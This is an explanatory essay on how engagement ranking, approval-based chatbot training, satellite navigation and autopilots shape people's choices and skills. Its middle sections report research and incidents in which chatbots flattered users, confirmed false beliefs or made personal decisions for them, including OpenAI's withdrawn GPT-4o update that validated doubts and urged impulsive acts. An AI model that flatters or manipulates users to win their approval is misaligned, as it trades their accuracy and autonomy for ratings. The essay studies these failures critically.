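A few new follows can change a chronological feed a lot, because accounts that post more take up more of it. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. While using a recommended feed, they follow ten activists who each post 20 times a day. When they switch back to the chronological feed, they receive 300 posts a day, 200 of them from the ten new accounts. To recover their earlier feed, they would have to work out which accounts they had found through recommendations and unfollow them.

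The same limit applies to an option that Instagram is introducing for American teenagers in December 2026 as part of a legal settlement. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chronological feed of only followed accounts. The option will remove new recommendations, but a 16-year-old who found most of those accounts through old recommendations will still see their posts.

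Other parts of the old feed depend on other people. Friends who have moved to group chats won't start posting again because one person changed a setting. And someone who turns off ranking in one app may spend more time in another, as the users in Guess and colleagues' study did. Algorithms chose less of what those users saw on Facebook and Instagram, but perhaps not much less of what they saw over the whole day.

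The results could be quite different if everyone switched to a chronological feed at once. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that experiments like the one by Guess and colleagues leave out how ranking changes what people post. An activist has reason to write posts that a ranked feed will spread, and giving a handful of volunteers chronological feeds won't change that. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for all users. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, although it rose in about a third of the months. Attention also spread more evenly across the accounts people already followed. But the simulated users could see only accounts they had retweeted before, so the model can't show whether they would have found different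 ones.

A lasting effect can be harmless. People choose to follow an account, and they also keep up for years with newspapers and friends they first met by chance. Someone who learned how they had come to follow an activist might be happy about it. They would find it harder to judge the selection they had chosen from, because they never saw the posts from news organisations that the feed left out.

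## Why does training on clicks and approval favour products that decide for the user?

A ranked feed sorts posts by how likely the user is to respond to them, but people can respond in several ways. The software estimates the chance of each one, such as a click, a like or a reply, multiplies it by a weight the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (like weight × chance of a like) + …

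*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this sum as the usual core of a ranking system, though the full formula often has hundreds more terms. The paper draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Choosing the weights is a central part of engagement optimization.

Suppose a user has a 30% chance of clicking on post A and a 20% chance of endorsing it, meaning they later say they were glad to have seen it. For post B, the chances are 15% and 60%. A system that ranks by clicks puts A first, even though the user is three times as likely to endorse B. If the system also counted endorsements, B would rank first whenever an endorsement had more than three-eighths the weight of a click.

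The company records every click but learns about endorsement only by asking people, and it can ask about very few posts, so it has to predict the other answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what people said. Predictions that weak stay close to the average. If the system put the chances of endorsement at 36% for A and 44% for B, an endorsement would have to be worth nearly two clicks for the system to favour B.

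The score also doesn't depend on who made the choice. Watch time goes up whether the user searched for a video or it started by itself. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less when they had to press a button to continue. A team that has to raise watch time therefore has a reason to remove the button, even if nobody on the team wants viewers to have less say.

### A user with two minds

A company might measure engagement simply because it wants to please people and takes what they do as evidence of what they like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even when the company has no other motive. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

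In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Each item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call moreishness. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stop. That self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

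A session therefore has two parts. In the first the user is still getting something out of it, and in the second they carry on only because each new item happens to catch them. On average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, and won't open it if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and that the company makes its content steadily more moreish.

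| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that saw only the middle column would think it was improving the product until the user abruptly quit. The level of moreishness that produces the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. Sessions would also reach 14 items if the company made its content interesting for longer and not moreish at all, but the user's benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session length whether it has made its content more moreish or interesting for longer.

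Kleinberg and colleagues accept that moreish content can be good for the user. Something that is hard to stop watching is often enjoyable too, and in another version of the model the user gains from a moderate amount of it. But they treat the forward-looking self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which is open to dispute. Someone who planned to watch a documentary and watched three comedies instead may not regret it. The model also assumes that people accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. If they overestimate it, they could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

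As *p* rises, fewer of the user's decisions to continue are deliberate. This can happen without the software deciding anything for the user, but removing a stopping point has much the same effect as deciding for them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The 2025 audit *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested whether people endorse what an engagement-based ranking picks for them. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and her colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

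Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger. The algorithm's selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other party and left readers feeling worse about that party. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So engagement was a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one in politics, where a tweet can hold someone's attention by annoying them.

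Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets shown to each person by that person's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the opposing party stayed about the same. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so few may have been civil tweets from opponents. Still, people who choose deliberately may choose to hear less disagreement, and a company that followed their stated wishes would help them do it.

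More recent data suggest how the weights can contribute. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. The posts available from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended to go slightly against them (−0.15). In a replication, the promoted posts again tended to go against Democrats' values, but they very slightly matched Republicans' values.

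Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things they objected to. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a 1% chance of a reply could add as much to a post's score as a 27% chance of a like. A user who argues with a post may then be shown more posts like it. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers haven't tested it experimentally, and the data on people's own likes and replies came from only 149 people.

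### From clicks to ratings

Chatbots don't rank posts, but many of them learn from a similar kind of signal. A developer first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then refines it with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to give each answer a score. In the standard method, the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer the first answer:

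chance of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first answer to the second, its score should be about one point higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Developers now also use other methods, such as training on examples written to fit a set of principles. But as Sharma and colleagues note, human feedback still has a central role and mostly captures what people prefer at the time.

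Suppose the person with the spring project asks a chatbot how to reply. The chatbot could write a polished acceptance or ask what they had hoped to do with the spring. A rater who spends a minute comparing the two may well prefer the acceptance, because it completes the task. The person will only find out in April, long after the rating, whether they are glad they accepted. A chatbot trained on many such comparisons would learn to complete the task, which is usually what the user wants, as when they ask it to fix a spreadsheet formula.

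Training on immediate approval can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic assistant leaves the decision with the user but contributes no judgment of its own. It tells a user who sounds keen on the project to accept, and praises one who sounds reluctant for setting boundaries.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

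OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how the problem got past OpenAI's checks. OpenAI asked testers to look at tone and style but didn't ask them to check for sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their responses with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

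OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, so they partly measure short-term approval. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on short-term approval, so the tests were likely to miss the faults that this training had introduced. The testers' unease was better evidence because they were judging the model rather than just enjoying it.

This account comes from the company itself, which called it an early assessment. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

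### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that people were handing over their judgment. Since transcripts rarely show whether anyone was disempowered, the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

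| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

All three severe rates are below one in a thousand. At the moderate level, action distortion is the most common, at about 1 in 113 conversations, and reality distortion is the least common, at about 1 in 245. A user at the moderate level regularly asks the assistant what to do or leaves some significant decisions to it. This is much closer to ordinary drift than the severe cases.

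The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of at least one kind varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

In the most detailed examples of action distortion, people let Claude run their romantic correspondence. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it gave them the exact words and emojis to send, told them to wait three or four hours before replying, and estimated their chances of success. They asked "what do I respond", sent the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction. Most conversations with action distortion potential didn't escalate, and people made much the same request at each new decision.

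Anthropic emphasises that these users asked for the scripts and verdicts Claude supplied, and weren't passive victims of manipulation. This matters for training because an assistant can end up making people's decisions simply by giving them what they ask for, even if it has no tendency to take over. Some users expressed regret over such messages, but signs of a regretted or inauthentic action appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since most people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

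However, the potential for harm doesn't always lead to harm. Someone who is bad at flirting and gets help with every message may end up in a happy relationship. The ratings are also uncertain. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. Severe reality distortion was reported so rarely that if the model wrongly applied that label to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up well over half of the reported cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The comparison between topics is safer, because a similar error rate across topics couldn't produce a gap as wide as 8% versus under 1%.

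### Do people approve of it?

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations by examining more than 500,000 that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so a preference for talking about relationships over code doesn't fully explain it.

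But ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that people had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. So users lower their ratings when they notice a harm, and may reward a harm they haven't noticed.

People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and they rate whole conversations, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred an answer that handed the decision back. Sharma and colleagues also allow for the simpler explanation that many people firmly want to defer. If so, the high ratings would accurately match their wishes, and the question would be whether they still endorse those wishes on reflection.

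If people approve of such answers, a preference model trained on human choices might push an assistant towards them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each, and another model labelled the disempowering ones. A direct verdict on a moral question would count as disempowering, for example, but asking about the user's own values wouldn't. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose the one it rated highest from larger and larger sets of these answers.

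If six in ten answers to each prompt were disempowering, someone who chose at random would pick one 60% of the time, however many answers there were. Someone who always avoided them would pick one only when every answer in the set was disempowering, which would happen about 13% of the time with four answers and almost never with 32. The preference model behaved much more like the random chooser, and the share of disempowering answers it picked hardly changed as the sets grew.

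The preference model didn't push assistants strongly towards taking over, but it didn't correct the tendency either, even though better answers were available. The result therefore doesn't show that approval training creates the tendency. The prompts were also artificial and the labels noisy. The grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version ended with a phrase like "but you know best". The result also concerns a single model, which Anthropic had trained for honesty as well as helpfulness. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour disempowering answers more strongly, and OpenAI added such ratings to its training in April 2025. The two companies' systems differ, but the evidence from both suggests that the danger comes from giving immediate approval more weight relative to everything else in the training.

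Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, which a release alone wouldn't explain. Conversations about personal matters became more common, and potential also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, so personal ones made up a larger share of the sample. Nobody has been able to separate these causes, and the figures don't show whether the rate rose among all users.

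### Does losing customers correct the problem?

Companies can reply that they want people to keep using the product for years, rather than clicks for their own sake, and that people eventually leave products that serve them badly. Some evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other poor content. These users were more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then recovered and rose above its previous level within three months. YouTube's earlier switch from counting clicks to including watch time also reduced clicks at first but improved retention later.

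In both of the first two cases, the early result was misleading. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. A company can therefore sincerely aim to keep its users for years and still choose most of its features based on two weeks of results. Surveys of overall satisfaction don't help much, because the answers barely change. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018, the number of people who reported the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

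A harm also lowers retention only if users notice it and blame the product. Someone whose assistant accepts the wrong project for them will notice at once and may switch it off, but someone who gradually stops working out their own view before reading a draft has no specific mistake to complain about. In the model of the two selves, users leave only when a product is worth less to them than doing something else, so a company can remove most of the benefit before it loses anyone. Retention figures also include people who stay because they can no longer manage without the assistant.

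Chatbot makers now say they are aiming for more than immediate approval. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 it added that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came for, though it also tracked how often they came back. Anthropic argues that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because users often hand over their judgment willingly, and it wants safeguards that recognise patterns across many conversations.

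Advertising makes these aims harder to keep. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* says social platforms try to keep users entertained to maximise use and exposure to advertisements. Milli and colleagues expect such companies to struggle to rank by stated preferences if people then spend less time on the site. By contrast, an extra hour of conversation with a chatbot sold by subscription uses computing power and brings in no more money, though the company still gains if customers feel unable to cancel.

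In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest plans. It said that the ads wouldn't influence answers and that it didn't optimise for time spent. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would remain ad-free. To check such promises, outsiders would need to know which measurements each company uses to decide whether to release a new version, and over how many weeks it collects them.

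## What have satellite navigation and autopilots done to the skills they replaced?

A company that sells satellite navigation gains little from a longer drive, so engagement optimization explains less here than it does for feeds. People follow turn-by-turn directions because they work, and airlines use autopilots for much the same reason. Both technologies are decades old, so researchers have had time to study what people who rely on them can still do without them.

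### Following a route and knowing a place

Suppose a visitor walks from a station to a hotel by turning left at a church and right after a bridge. If they remember the turns, they have route knowledge and can repeat the walk. If they also know where the station, church and hotel lie in relation to one another, they have survey knowledge, or a mental map. They would need that map to find another way if the bridge closed.

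People with a paper map find their position on it, choose a route, remember the next few turns and check that the streets match. In doing so, they learn how places connect. A phone finds the position, plans the route and announces each turn. According to *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load*, people then tend to follow the directions passively and pay less attention to their surroundings. They still choose the destination, but they no longer make the smaller decisions through which they would have learned the area.

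Münzer, Zimmer and colleagues (2006), in *Computer-assisted navigation and the acquisition of route and survey knowledge*, compared people who followed a computer's directions with people who used a map. According to the summary in Löwen, Krukar and Schwering's *Spatial Learning with Orientation Maps* (2019), both groups knew the route well afterwards, but only the map users had good survey knowledge. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* adds that the map users also remembered the intersections better. Both summaries can be right if the computer users knew the route well, but less well than the map users.

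Toru Ishikawa and colleagues got a less favorable result for GPS in a 2008 study, described in *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008). They asked 66 people to find six places on foot, each at most 325 yards and three turns from the start. Those with a GPS phone stopped more often and walked further and more slowly than those with a paper map, and they drew poor sketches of the routes afterwards. This was partly because the phone's screen often couldn't show the walker and the destination together, and many participants had never used such a phone.

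The people who did best in that experiment had first walked each route with a researcher and then had to find it alone. They made no decisions on the first walk either, so being led doesn't always prevent learning. But they had no screen to look at, and they soon had to use what they remembered.

*Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* tested the effect of planning more directly by comparing aids that required different amounts of it. People whose device displayed a route simply followed it, and were worse at recognising scenes from the walk than people with a paper map that had no route marked. Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* that many walkers already choose a simpler app mode that displays only the map, without announcing every turn.

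### Brain activity during navigation

In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) compared people's brain activity when they chose a route and when they followed instructions. Twenty-four people studied the layout of Soho, a dense district of London, and took a two-hour tour of it. The next day they watched films of ten walks through its streets in a brain scanner. For five of the films, they had to choose the best way to a destination at each junction. For the other five, the screen told them which button to press. The researchers varied which films went with which task, so differences between the streets are unlikely to explain the results.

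When people navigating for themselves entered a street that led on to more streets than the previous one, activity increased at the back of the right hippocampus, part of a brain structure essential for remembering places. When a detour forced them to replan, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with the number of streets they had to consider. Neither pattern appeared when they followed on-screen instructions about which button to press.

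The experiment used on-screen instructions, which are a fair imitation of satellite navigation. The results suggest that people don't consult their mental map when they don't need it. But the experiment covered only a single session, so it doesn't show whether often skipping this work makes people worse at it.

### Does the ability itself decline?

Someone who learns little about one town because they followed a phone's directions can still learn the next town without the phone. It would be more serious if years of guidance weakened their ability to learn any town.

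*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) studied 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. The researchers estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested them in virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, and people learned which path in each neighbouring pair hid an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. People who had learned where a path lay among the landmarks could still find its object, but those who had learned a rule such as "go left on seeing the pyramids" would now often go wrong.

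People with more GPS experience did slightly worse the first time they faced the regrouped paths. In another maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.26, so GPS experience accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between people.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. The more they had used GPS in the meantime, the worse they did, relative to their earlier scores, at map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and at their second attempt with the regrouped paths (−0.68). With so few people, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. GPS use had no apparent link with performance on the first attempt, although the original study had found one. The researchers reported 22 correlations for the follow-up, seven of which were statistically significant.

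A poor memory for places may also lead people to use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because people who had used GPS for longer didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But in one maze those ratings were unrelated to any result, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse with the regrouped paths. Someone could therefore have a weak spatial memory, use GPS because of it, and still report a good sense of direction. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and changes in self-rated sense of direction could have been anything from −0.92 to 0.98, almost the full possible range.

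To establish cause, researchers have to decide who gets which aid. Münzer and Ishikawa assigned the aids for single walks, so their results are good evidence about what people learn on a walk. Studies of long-term use have mostly compared people who had already chosen how much to use GPS. *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2019) tested a model in which long-term GPS use weakens people's ability to rotate objects in their minds and imagine other viewpoints, which then makes it harder to learn new places. The same correlations could arise if people who are bad at mental rotation use GPS more, and more elaborate statistics don't rule this out.

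The meta-analysis *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* screened 907 articles and pooled 18 studies. People who used GPS more had poorer mental representations of their environment and a poorer perceived sense of direction. Hedrih (2024), in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, describes these differences as slight and reports no significant link between GPS use and wayfinding. Dolan (2024), in *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, also reports a study in which relying on GPS didn't appear to affect wayfinding. There is therefore good evidence that guidance reduces learning about a particular place, but only weak evidence that it damages the general ability to navigate. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to several months with or without guidance, then tested them all without it, would be much more informative.

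### What Inuit hunters know

When people learn to navigate from one another, the skill can disappear even if no one who has it forgets it. Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described this risk in *Satellite Culture* (2005), a study of Igloolik, an Inuit community in Arctic Canada. Experienced hunters there can find their way across apparently featureless country by wind direction, snowdrifts shaped by prevailing winds, the stars, and the tides and currents under the sea ice. They learned this over years of travelling with older hunters.

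Hunters adopted GPS because it was useful, especially in fog. A hunter who already knows the land can use the device as a supplement and will recognise when a straight line on the screen crosses dangerous ice. A young hunter with a GPS receiver can travel without the long apprenticeship, but may have no other way to navigate if the batteries fail in the cold.

Each hunter loses little by taking the receiver along. But if most young people carry one instead of learning the old method, the next generation will have fewer teachers, and someone who wants to learn it may be unable to. Aporta and Higgs based their account on fieldwork and interviews, which can show how people learn and what elders worry about, but not how many accidents GPS has caused or prevented.

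Something similar may be happening in places where people learned to find their way with road atlases. For *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages and found results consistent with the worry that younger adults are failing to develop navigation skills. But they relied on people's own reports, and a single survey can't separate the effects of growing up with GPS from those of being young.

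### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried about the next generation of industrial workers. She wrote mainly about plants such as chemical works and power stations, where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. She noted that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which their successors would never have done.

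She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be rare and difficult, and automation can make them harder by taking away the easy, routine work that would have kept the operator in practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average at that moment.

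Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge observed that people who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without this preparation.

Watching the computer isn't a good substitute for practice. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Companies sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean.

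Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so it should teach general ways of solving problems. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### Which flying skills last

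Three decades later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of this argument on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots were very experienced, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers counted their significant errors.

The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand. They rarely strayed from their course or speed during final approaches without the autopilot, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer. The pilots had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions.

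Pilots did worse when they also had to work out where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons on the ground, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could still operate the equipment but did not keep checking the chart and planning the next step.

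The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the warning system.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
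| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised handling confusing instrument readings did no better, possibly because airline pilots train for only a few familiar failures.

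Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. On this evidence, well-learned manual skills last much better than mental ones. Casner told Inside Science that such manual skills resemble tying shoes or riding a bike, while mental skills require a person to stop and think. A 1971 study of pilots who hadn't flown for four months found the same difference.

The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so we have to infer that the pilots had once been better. Casner and colleagues also asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps they had stopped following the route whenever the computer flew it, and so lost the habit. But easily distracted people would probably do worse on both measures even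 without years of automation.

### Air France 447 and manual flying

The airspeed failure in the simulator resembled a real one. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed, and the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected and a co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and stalled, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

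The BEA's findings only partly support the view, often repeated, that the accident proves automation makes pilots forget how to fly. The co-pilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude, so they may have lacked these skills from the beginning. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped at very low measured speeds and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had experienced similar failures in cruise and landed safely.

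Regulators responded with advice and training rules. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and its European counterpart issued similar advice. Since March 2019, American airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying manually without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. A 2022 FAA circular recommends policies for hand-flying, monitoring and managing the aircraft's energy, but airlines decide how much manual flying to allow on ordinary flights.

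Flying by hand more often would mainly maintain the skill that held up best in Casner and colleagues' experiment. The researchers thought that even this practice probably wouldn't keep instrument reading sharp if the flight director stayed on, because the pilot would only have to follow its commands. Pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults, or to follow closely what the computer is doing. The researchers doubted that anyone can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

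### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control, as the earlier example of someone who uses GPS but can't navigate by the stars shows. These tools also have large benefits. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously since the 1970s, partly because of automation and partly because of better engines, weather radar and training. Satellite navigation lets people drive alone through cities they have never seen. It may matter most to people with little confidence in their sense of direction, some of whom might otherwise stay at home. In Dahmani and Bohbot's study, this group also felt the most dependent on it.

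An autopilot can make flying safer overall even if the loss of skill causes some deaths. Suppose that hand-flying would cause 50 fatal crashes in ten million flights. An autopilot prevents all of these, but unexpectedly returns control to the crew on 1,000 flights. If unpractised crews crash on one in 100 of those flights, there will be ten crashes. If practised crews crash on only one in 1,000, there will be one. Removing the autopilot would be a terrible mistake, because it saves 40 aircraft even with unpractised crews, but neglecting practice would also be a mistake, because practice would save nine more.

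How much practice people need depends largely on what happens when the tool fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A driver whose phone dies can usually pull over and ask someone the way, so they can get by with poor navigation skills. Pilots can't stop in mid-air, and a hunter on sea ice may have nobody to ask. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, even a skilled person may be too slow. Bainbridge argued that engineers then need a reliable automatic response, and that they shouldn't build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

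People may also need the skill to notice that the tool has failed, because a backup that switches on after a failure won't help if they don't know about the failure. A driver who has never formed a mental map is less likely to realise that the directions lead to a different town with the same name. In the simulator, all five pilots who didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others strayed from their altitude.

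A skill can also matter to the person who has it even if the machine never fails. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

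## Does AI help weaken skill in medicine, schoolwork and programming?

Few people have used an AI assistant for more than a few years, whereas pilots have worked with autopilots for whole careers. Most research on how AI assistants affect skill therefore relies on short experiments or on records from workplaces that have just adopted a tool. The studies also measure different outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse.

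Suppose a school gives its students a chatbot for algebra. The easiest outcome to measure is how many problems they solve with it. Another is how many they solve after the school takes it away. The school probably cares most about how much they learn over the year, but it can judge the chatbot's effect on that only by comparing them with similar students who had no chatbot. A student who solves 50 out of 100 problems unaided in September and 60 in June has improved. But if she would have reached 70 without the chatbot, it has halved her improvement, and nobody could tell from her scores alone.

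Learners who rely on AI mainly risk never acquiring a skill, while experienced workers risk losing one they already have. Only the experienced workers' loss is deskilling, and we can infer little about it from evidence about learners.

AI can also improve people's work only while they use it, without weakening their skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better emails and social media posts with AI but did no better on later tasks they did alone. It also cites Wiles and colleagues, who likened AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science because the consultants' new technical abilities didn't last once they lost access to it.

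### Finding growths without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did many examinations without it.

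The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months or so before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without its help in the three months afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

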